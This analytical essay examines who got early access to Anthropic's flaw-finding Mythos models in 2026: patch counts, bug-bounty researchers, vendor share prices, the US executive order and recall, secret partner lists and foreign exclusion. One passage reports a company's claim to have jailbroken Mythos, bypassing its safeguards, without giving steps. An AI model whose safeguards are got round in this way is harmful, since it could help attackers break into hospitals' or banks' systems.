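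By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that the 90-day window had barely started and that its count probably left out some patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

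Mosk found that, relative to Chinese firms, the share of the chosen firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But this share can fall without any drop in attacks if firms disclose more flaws. For example, if a company discloses 500 flaws a month and attackers exploit 7 of them, the share is 1.4%. If it then discloses 1,500 a month and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls by two thirds, to under 0.5%.

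The number of exploited flaws at the chosen firms did not change significantly compared with the large non-Chinese firms. It stayed at about 6.5 a month across all the chosen firms, counting attacks within three months of disclosure. Attackers had not been using the extra flaws, so fixing them may prevent later attacks, but Mosk could not yet detect that benefit. He calls the fall in the share of flaws that were exploited only suggestive, because with just 13 chosen firms the estimate may look more precise than it is. Because exploitation is rare, he can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before it is public, also continued at about four a month. A benefit there would take time to appear, because attackers had prepared most of that summer's zero-days before the launch.

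Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches. Many organisations are slow to install them, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Publicly available exploit code increased about as fast as disclosures.

### Researchers without the model

Large software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Many of these researchers work alone. Those outside the chosen firms suddenly had to compete without Mythos against the companies' own teams, who had access to it.

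Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and compared them by the share of their 2024 work that was on the chosen firms' code. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected from a comparison with researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other non-Chinese companies. As a group, the researchers were as likely as before to be active in a given month, but they moved to software where they faced less competition.

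The change per person was small. Even the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the chosen firms' code reported, on average, only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of that decline may have begun earlier, since their reports on that code were already falling slowly during 2025. Even so, outsiders' reports to the chosen firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024.

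The shift spread some of Glasswing's benefit to excluded companies, which now had more people checking their products. The extra finds raised those companies' counts, so comparing the chosen firms with them slightly understates the effect of early access. The researchers may have lost income. Mosk notes that changes in bounty prices suggest the returns to this work fell, though nobody has measured by how much. In Emerson's terms, a company that can find new flaws itself depends less on outsiders and can probably pay them less.

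### Sales and share prices

A company can find many more flaws in its products without gaining any customers. Security vendors are the most likely to turn early access into sales, and two security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were named partners from the first day.

Investors seem to have welcomed the firms' selection at first. Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* reports that CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% on the announcement and Palo Alto's nearly 5%. Two days later, both stocks fell as investors worried that such models would make security products obsolete. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports losses that day of 7.5% for CrowdStrike and 3.9% for Palo Alto. SentinelOne, which was not a named partner, lost 5.4%, so being chosen gave no obvious protection. Shares across the industry had fallen in the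 same way in March, when Fortune revealed that the model existed.

Share prices recovered across nearly the whole industry in May. CrowdStrike gained 64% over the month and Palo Alto 57%, while a fund that holds 30 security companies gained 37%, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). It is hard to attribute the two firms' larger gains to early access, because Fortinet, which was not a launch partner, had risen more by 21 May. It was up 54% for the month, compared with 46% for CrowdStrike and 38% for Palo Alto, according to Webull, and had reported strong demand from customers. Zscaler, which did have the model, lost 32% in one day after a weak sales forecast. Analysts mostly attributed the winners' gains to their size and range of products.

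CrowdStrike added $333 million of annual recurring revenue in its second quarter, 51% more than a year earlier, according to Vellante's *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge* (2026). Vellante credits customers who bought more protection because Mythos alarmed them, and CrowdStrike already having its software on their computers. Any large security vendor could profit from that alarm, with or without early access. CrowdStrike added $419 million the next quarter, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes to customers consolidating their purchases on CrowdStrike's platform.

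Membership may bring a substantial commercial advantage, but no published study appears to have measured it by comparing sales, contracts or share prices at admitted and refused vendors while allowing for their other differences. Members clearly thought the association worth advertising. Zscaler's announcement moved quickly from Mythos to the merits of its own products and ended with a sales pitch: "The adversary already has the model. So do we."

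### What Anthropic gained, and whether it amounts to power

Anthropic received publicity that would have been hard to buy. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that the press had accepted without question that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence favours Anthropic on that point. Mosk cites a US government test of writing exploits in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for a leading Chinese model.

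Anthropic also learned from its partners, turning methods they had developed together into tools for customers who qualify. Its May update promoted Claude Security, its own code-scanning product. Some members were also Anthropic customers. Zscaler announced in the same post that it would build Claude Opus 4.7 into two of its products, and Netskope, which joined in June, sells a security product that uses Claude. These deals could be favours in return for access, but a security company that had tried Anthropic's models and liked them would do the same. Zscaler's post also praised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his attention to the dangers of AI. Leverage would produce this kind of praise, but companies often flatter their suppliers, so it is weak evidence of leverage.

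Mosk's headline result is good evidence that the model was valuable, but it does little to show that choosing partners gave Anthropic leverage. Chinese and Russian firms could not get access by investing in Anthropic, praising it or buying more from it, because their ownership ruled them out. Anthropic's choice gave it bargaining power only over firms it might have admitted. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms comes closest to measuring what such firms stood to lose, but its estimate is smaller and much less certain.

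They also had a partial substitute in Opus 4.7, which was generally available. Anthropic reported that Claude Security customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But it was a good deal weaker than Mythos Preview at finding flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A browser maker that Anthropic turned away in April would therefore have had good reason to keep asking for access.

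## The US government joins the choice

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to choose their early-access partners together with the government. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and by the end of the month OpenAI was showing officials its list of early users. In April, a browser maker that wanted Mythos Preview had to persuade only Anthropic, but from June such a company also had reason to seek support from federal officials.

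### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review of models with strong hacking abilities. The agencies assess these models with classified tests and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Officials can share the results with developers "as appropriate", but they don't have to.

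The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that joins can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", who get the model early to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

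The 30 days come before the release to partners, though press reports often described them as a review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to admit its partners on 1 October and the public on 1 December. The government could have the model from 1 September, three months before the public, while the partners would have it two months before the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on the partners' lead, so the government and a developer could agree never to release a model more widely. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" either.

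Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios' *Scoop*, David Sacks, an investor who was then advising Trump on AI, secured this concession because he feared that the biggest developers would capture a licensing system. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. It does not affect any powers they have under other laws, including export controls.

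### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had the same underlying capabilities but fewer safeguards, was for selected users. One official told Axios that officials had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both models now needed a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, could access them. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

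The official said that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. CyberScoop traced the alarm to a report by Amazon, an Anthropic investor, about Fable.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the report justified a recall. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, agreed with it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty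 much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. The official told Axios that the government also wanted time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own defences. That reason doesn't depend on how new the technique was.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who used the models, since they could vet those organisations but not the public.

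The same day, OpenAI began a limited preview of three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable. It had planned an open launch but restricted the release at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 partners. A government that can strike names from a list has much more power than one that only sees it. OpenAI's wording fits either arrangement, and the company did not identify the partners when it began the preview.

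The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part in the approval, according to Quartz (2026). They had raised concerns, which OpenAI then resolved.

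| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Offline | Offline | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Offline | More than 100 US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | Public worldwide | Selected US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 9 July | Public worldwide | Selected US organisations | Public |

Access to Mythos 5 stayed limited to American organisations for at least nine days after the legal controls ended. By then, Anthropic was coordinating with the government over whom to admit next, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials therefore seem to have kept their influence over the choice of partners after giving up the formal power that first gave it to them.

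### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The June order had called for one to stop defenders from duplicating each other's scans, confirm the flaws they find and get patches to the organisations that need them. That part of the order gives the clearinghouse no role in deciding who can use a model.

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said the administration was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. According to Quartz (2026), one of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would have authority over the partners in each new release, and that developers would need the government's agreement before bringing partners in. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access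 to frontier AI* reports that a White House official replied that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

This evidence is thin. Quartz and The Next Web both relied on CNBC, so the claim about Gold Eagle comes from one anonymous person. The claim also fits poorly with what the developers did later. Anthropic aimed to make decisions on the lowest tier of its October access programme within two days, which would be hard if the White House had to clear every name, and it mentions working with the US government only for the highest tier. Officials may approve only the partners who get a model before its release, or the plan CNBC described may have been scaled back.

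### A framework that only some companies have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House had invited AI companies to review the text. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were the large ones and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published.

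Some of the framework's contents are known. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models, whose inner workings they keep private, for review under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly exempts open models once a developer has released them. A source familiar with the discussions said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

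Companies that wanted to become trusted partners had little information about the programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that applicants did not understand how the programme worked. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, had counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August and found no published criteria for admission. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. There is no sign that the White House had published the framework by early December.

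On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was the most prominent agreement of the autumn, but it does not appear to cover early access. An auditor could check how a company had chosen its early users, but only if the audit's scope included it.

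### How voluntary it is

Officials' descriptions of their own role are hard to reconcile with the White House's position. When the controls on Fable ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. Altman also described an approval process. A developer considering a government request in late June knew that Anthropic had turned one down and had then lost two products.

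The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. The administration sets the standard a model must meet, decides who may use it early and determines when the public gets it. The think tank is progressive and often criticizes Trump, but the business press had said much the same in June. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the administration had promised not to create a licensing regime and then "moved to do exactly that".

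"De facto licensing" fairly describes June and early July, but less clearly the rest of the year. A licensing system needs a regulator that will reliably refuse, and there are no further known cases of the government blocking an American model after July. Developers may have complied in advance, leaving the government nothing to refuse, or the government may have lost interest in blocking models.

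Developers' cooperation also began before the directive. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (May 2026), people at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House. Axios wrote that the companies saw this as necessary to avoid "more draconian steps". In June, the White House publicly pressed Meta to submit its models for review as OpenAI and Google did, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

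OpenAI complied but objected to officials choosing its customers. Its announcement said that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI was still willing to have officials test its models. According to Just Security, one of its executives had told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, and that no single lab should make that decision by itself.

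### The case for a government role

A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital or a bank repair its systems, but it can also help an attacker shut down the hospital or freeze a payment network. The Brennan Center makes this point in its account of the June order, although it is critical of the administration. If such an attack succeeds, the government has to deal with all of the damage, and the developer bears only a small part of it. The government also has many old systems of its own to repair, and better intelligence than any developer can get about which networks foreign attackers are trying to enter.

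Officials may also notice organisations that a developer would overlook. The order directs CISA to help get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, to "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Small utilities buy few tokens and bring no prestige to a launch, so a developer has little commercial reason to put them first. None of Glasswing's launch partners was a small utility.

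Critics of the process mostly accept this much. De Mooy calls security review before release "reasonable in principle" and notes that governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic attacked the directive but wrote in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

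The case for secrecy is much weaker than the case for review. De Mooy compares the order with older export controls, which specified publicly what encryption strength or computing performance triggered them, so developers could tell whether they were covered. Only the government's methods of assessment were secret. The tests for a covered model may need to stay classified, since publishing them would show attackers which abilities officials fear and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't mean the criteria for trusted partners must be secret too. Anthropic has published detailed lists of the documents that applicants for Mythos must supply, apparently without making the model easier to steal.

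The government's competence is also in question. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had neither prepared nor hired the experts they needed. According to PYMNTS, he called the result an "almost vibes-based system". The administration has reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments, which will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the government's expertise has improved.

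### Sacks and the race with China

David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI czar by the time of the GPT-5.6 preview, became the best-known critic of the restrictions among Trump's allies. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he recalls that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and warns, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. According to The Next Web, Sacks responded that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

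The delays can't have set developers back much. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began, and holding back a finished model doesn't stop its developer from building the next one, as Chatham House points out. Losing customers could hurt developers more. Every business that had built on Fable learned in June that a government decision could switch it off overnight, and an open model running on the customer's own computers doesn't carry that risk. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the intervention was "hugely bearish" for investors. His forecast looks wrong for at least one company, since Anthropic held the largest stock-market flotation on record in November.

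Sacks's argument also bears on the extent of the government's power, because the August framework does not cover open models. An American security company that officials keep off a partner list can download Kimi K3 without permission. How good a substitute that is remains disputed. Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, but Mythos Preview had far outscored a leading Chinese model in the US government's exploit-writing test.

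### Who can now reward or punish whom

Before June, a firm that wanted early access could try several developers, each with its own list. SentinelOne, for example, was not a named Glasswing partner but got into OpenAI's programme. If every developer needs approval from the same officials, a refusal by those officials shuts the firm out of every programme. Competition between developers then protects the firm only through open models and whatever is already on public sale. Government approval can therefore create a monopoly over admission where there was none, rather than just transfer the developers' power to someone else.

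Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to engage "proactively" with the relevant agencies so that they would be well placed to become trusted partners, according to Just Security. The advice is sensible, but it is also how people treat someone who can grant favours, and Just Security calls the relationship one of patronage. No source has shown that a company gave officials anything in return for a place.

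Under the order, developers choose partners jointly with the government, so they keep some of their leverage over applicants, who may now need to please both. But developers have also become applicants themselves, and they have far more at stake than the firms on their lists.

Some invented numbers show why the power to delay one developer is so valuable. Suppose a new model earns 300 million dollars a month while it is the best available and 100 million a month after a competitor matches it, which will happen in three months. Over a year the developer earns

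$$3 \times 300 + 9 \times 100 = 1{,}800 \text{ million dollars.}$$

If officials hold the model back for a month and leave the competitor alone, the developer earns nothing from it in the first month and has only two months in the lead:

$$2 \times 300 + 9 \times 100 = 1{,}500 \text{ million.}$$

The developer would accept any demand that cost it less than 300 million to avoid being delayed alone. If officials delay both companies by a month, the developer keeps its three months in the lead and earns 3 × 300 + 8 × 100 = 1,700 million, so it loses only 100 million. In this example, officials have three times as much leverage when they can single out a company as when they must treat competitors alike. A fixed review period for every covered model would remove much of that leverage while keeping the security benefit.

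Anthropic's behaviour after the directive is the clearest sign of such leverage. It had refused to pause its release and, according to Politico, resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about the government's ability to turn off its products. Some of these promises may be good policy that Anthropic would have adopted anyway, since it had already given the government access to Fable before the launch.

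It is harder to establish whether the directive was also a punishment. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the two were still fighting in court. That history, the lack of stated reasons and the weak technical evidence all make retaliation plausible. But Anthropic had gone ahead with a release that officials had asked it to pause, and two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, a company it had no comparable dispute with. OpenAI got gentler treatment, but it had also shown officials its plans and agreed to their request.

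The government may soon have a financial interest in its choices as well. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government equity stake, according to Quartz. A government that owned part of OpenAI and could delay Anthropic's models would have the same conflict of interest that OpenAI's Startup Fund had when it owned part of Harvey, on a far larger scale. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility of a president holding back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor his family has invested in.

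Its best-known example is a hypothetical about elections. Without public rules, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, refuse the Democratic National Committee and keep both decisions secret. Nobody has reported anything like this. The favoured party would gain very little from a 13-day lead over a slightly weaker public model. The danger grows with the lead time and the capability gap. It would be most serious with a model like Mythos, because one party could find and fix the vulnerabilities in its networks while the other party's remained open.

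A developer could also have favoured one party over the other in granting access, and no law would clearly have stopped it. But the refused party could have gone to a competing developer, and the first developer would not have been competing in the election, whereas an administration is run by one of the two parties.

### What a court or Congress could review

In principle, a decision should be easier to challenge when the government makes it instead of a company. The US Constitution restricts officials but leaves private companies mostly free to choose their customers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress views the officials dislike. If officials made a developer exclude the Democrats, or a firm that had criticised the president, the excluded party would have a much stronger case than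 Windsurf had against Anthropic.

Such a case is hard to bring because of how the government has joined the choice. The developer still announces the list, officially of its own accord, so an excluded firm would first have to prove that officials were responsible, with no written decision or published criteria to point to. The order itself creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, although it cannot take away rights under the Constitution or other laws.

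The directive of 12 June was more clearly a government act, and Anthropic could have sued over it, though with uncertain chances. The 2018 law behind most Commerce Department export controls exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that the department exceeded its powers. Few lawsuits move as fast as the negotiations did, which got Anthropic its models back in less than three weeks.

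A formal licensing system would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Just Security expects that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing one without a statute, and the June order invokes no statute. The administration therefore has a legal reason to keep the framework voluntary, besides its stated dislike of regulation, because courts have no compulsory rule to strike down as long as developers agree to what officials ask.

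Congress faces fewer obstacles. It could demand the framework and the partner list, in closed session if necessary, or replace the arrangement with a statute. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in June that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Several senators wrote to the administration in the summer to ask for information about the framework. By early December, members had proposed several bills on frontier AI, but none had become law.

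## Companies and governments outside the United States

Foreign organisations mostly got access to Mythos-class models later than American organisations did, and some never got it. In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided which foreign organisations could use Mythos Preview. From June the US government took part in these decisions, and by September it was asking developers not to give new models to a close ally's official testers.

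### Companies that Anthropic will not serve

Anthropic had shut out some foreign companies well before Mythos. It sells Claude only in countries on a published list, which omits China and Russia. Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere until September 2025, when Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries not on the list. Anthropic argued that the law in places like China can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude for military purposes or distil it into competing models.

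This rule leaves Anthropic much less room for favours than choosing Glasswing's members did. A company can tell from its own ownership whether the rule excludes it, and it can't improve its chances by praising Anthropic or buying more from it. But the rule is crude. It treats a Chinese maker of hospital software the same as a Chinese military supplier, and it also excludes several of Anthropic's competitors.

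### When foreign organisations got Mythos

The eleven launch partners that Anthropic named on 7 April were all American. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats express frustration about this.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, seems to have been an exception. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, so the institute presumably had Mythos Preview before the launch. But the institute would have had the model for testing, which helps a British bank or hospital much less than scanning its own software with the model.

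Other foreign organisations had to wait eight weeks, until the 2 June expansion brought in BT, Hitachi and, reportedly, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic did not name the new members, so its announcement doesn't show when any particular Japanese or European bank got the model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department's directive cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, points out that the directive at first made no exception for allies. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

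| Date | Foreign access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No Claude models for Chinese-controlled companies | Anthropic |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview for British testers, but no foreign launch partners | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview for organisations in more than 15 countries | Anthropic |
| 12 June | No Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Commerce Department |
| 1 July | Fable 5 worldwide, Mythos 5 still for US organisations | Commerce Department for Fable, Anthropic and officials for Mythos |
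| Early September | Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only, without British testing | Anthropic, reportedly at the White House's request |
| 11 October | British testers may receive unreleased models again, according to the Telegraph | White House |

Neither Anthropic nor the US government has published a list of the foreign organisations that asked for access and didn't get it. Britain's dispute over Mythos 5.1 is the best-documented case of a foreign government losing access and asking for it back.

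### The request about British testers

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. Britain has no legal right to access the models, whereas the EU has powers to evaluate them.

When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in early September, it wrote that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the government to admit others, including international partners. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

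A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. That aim is sensible for a model that finds flaws in software that both the United States and Britain use, since each additional holder gives thieves another place to steal it from. But one experienced government tester adds very little to that risk, and British findings could help American agencies decide what to fix first.

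The official also said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A policy of keeping models from the British until US tests were over is hard to reconcile with Kelly's report that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed. The official may have meant only that the United States goes first, as the June executive order already offered the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners received it. If so, the White House was treating an ally's safety testers like any other early user, although a pre-release test is much less useful if it starts only days before release.

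On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to the report, as relayed in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the institute could again have unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Telegraph appears to be the only original source for this. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reported change allows developers to share models but does not require it, so they can still decide which models the institute gets and when.

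It isn't known what Narayan said or offered. Britain did have testing expertise that Washington valued, since in July the institute had tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Few other countries have testers as good. In Emerson's terms, giving the stronger party something it values makes it depend more on the weaker one, which makes their power more equal. The timing also suggests that Washington's attitude had changed, as two days earlier Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models.

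### Data centres in exchange for access

Most countries have less to offer than Britain. Writing before the June directive, Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that these countries will need something to bargain with because access to frontier models will stay selective.

Security is one of Leicht's reasons. Developers want defenders to have dangerous models first, and they want to stop competitors from distilling them, so they will check customers more strictly. Computing capacity is another reason. Traditional software companies can sell one more licence at almost no cost, so they have usually been willing to serve large foreign markets. An AI developer that is short of chips can serve a new customer only by giving less to someone else, so it cares less about losing such a market. Leicht also expected the US government to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks.

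He predicted that a new model would go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, mostly American, and to everyone else a few months later. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 followed roughly that order, but the public fared better than he expected, since Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July. He also wrote that frontier capabilities kept getting more expensive, but Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did seven months earlier. The lower price weakens the claim that only the richest customers will be able to afford the best models, though it doesn't prove that computing is plentiful, because a stronger model may use more tokens on each task.

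His main remedy is for US allies to offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for data centres, in return for a contract that promises access to frontier models. If the company breaks the contract, the host can cut off the power. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to 40 billion dollars. If the owner writes that off evenly over five years, each idle month wastes

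$$\frac{40{,}000}{60} \approx 670 \text{ million dollars.}$$

A company facing that loss would lobby hard against a cutoff, but the officials it lobbied wouldn't bear the loss themselves. In June the government accepted a measure that took Fable 5 away from American customers as well as foreign ones, so commercial damage evidently doesn't always deter it. The host would also hurt its own economy if local businesses relied on the data centre.

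The United Arab Emirates has made such a bargain. In return for an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Hosting the campus gave the Emirates influence, but also gave Washington more ways to influence the Emirates. Leicht's plan still looks better than having nothing to trade, at least for countries with spare electricity.

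### Africa's position

Most African countries lack the electricity for large AI data centres. Ethiopia's entire power system can generate about 9,500 megawatts, less than the 10,000 planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026). Gorsky, of the Holon Institute of Technology in Israel, argues that African states are exposed to AI-assisted attacks but shut out of the best defence against them. They can't build frontier models, most can't run them, and he found no African government, company or university among Glasswing's members.

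An organisation with few security staff might get little from Mythos even if Anthropic admitted it to the project, because someone has to check the flaws the model finds and install the fixes. Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in 2023, compared with 482,985 in the United States.

Gorsky overstates Africa's exclusion by treating it as total. Anthropic did not publish the full list of members, so the unnamed ones could have included an African organisation. African users also benefit when Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw that Mythos found. His most concrete evidence of harm concerns fraud against mobile-money services, which a model that finds software flaws would do little to stop, because the criminals use deepfakes and forged documents to pass identity checks.

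His argument is much stronger on networks. By his figures, Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Anthropic's ownership rule keeps Huawei from searching its own code with Claude, so it cannot pass the benefit of Mythos on to its African customers the way an American software maker can. A telephone company in Ethiopia may be less well protected because of a rule that Anthropic aimed at China. Replacing the equipment would take years and cost more than many operators can afford. African governments chose Huawei for its good prices and financing, long before anyone knew that a supplier's nationality would affect its access to defensive AI.

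In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Training specialists and building power stations takes much longer, so Gorsky recommends measures that could work within a year: joining arrangements to share intelligence about attacks, adopting European rules on AI rather than drafting new ones, and negotiating with developers for access. Sharing intelligence looks the most promising, because African countries have data on local fraud that others lack, and they can start sharing it without Anthropic's permission.

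### What national capability can replace

Woodward and Rogoyski examine how much of this dependence a country can end by itself, and conclude that nearly everyone is unable to train a frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of a leading training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. However, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months.

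These two trends give a rough price for staying a year behind. Suppose that the leading training run cost 300 million dollars last year. This year's costs 3.5 × 300 = 1,050 million, while repeating last year's result costs

$$300 \times 2^{-12/8} \approx 106 \text{ million.}$$

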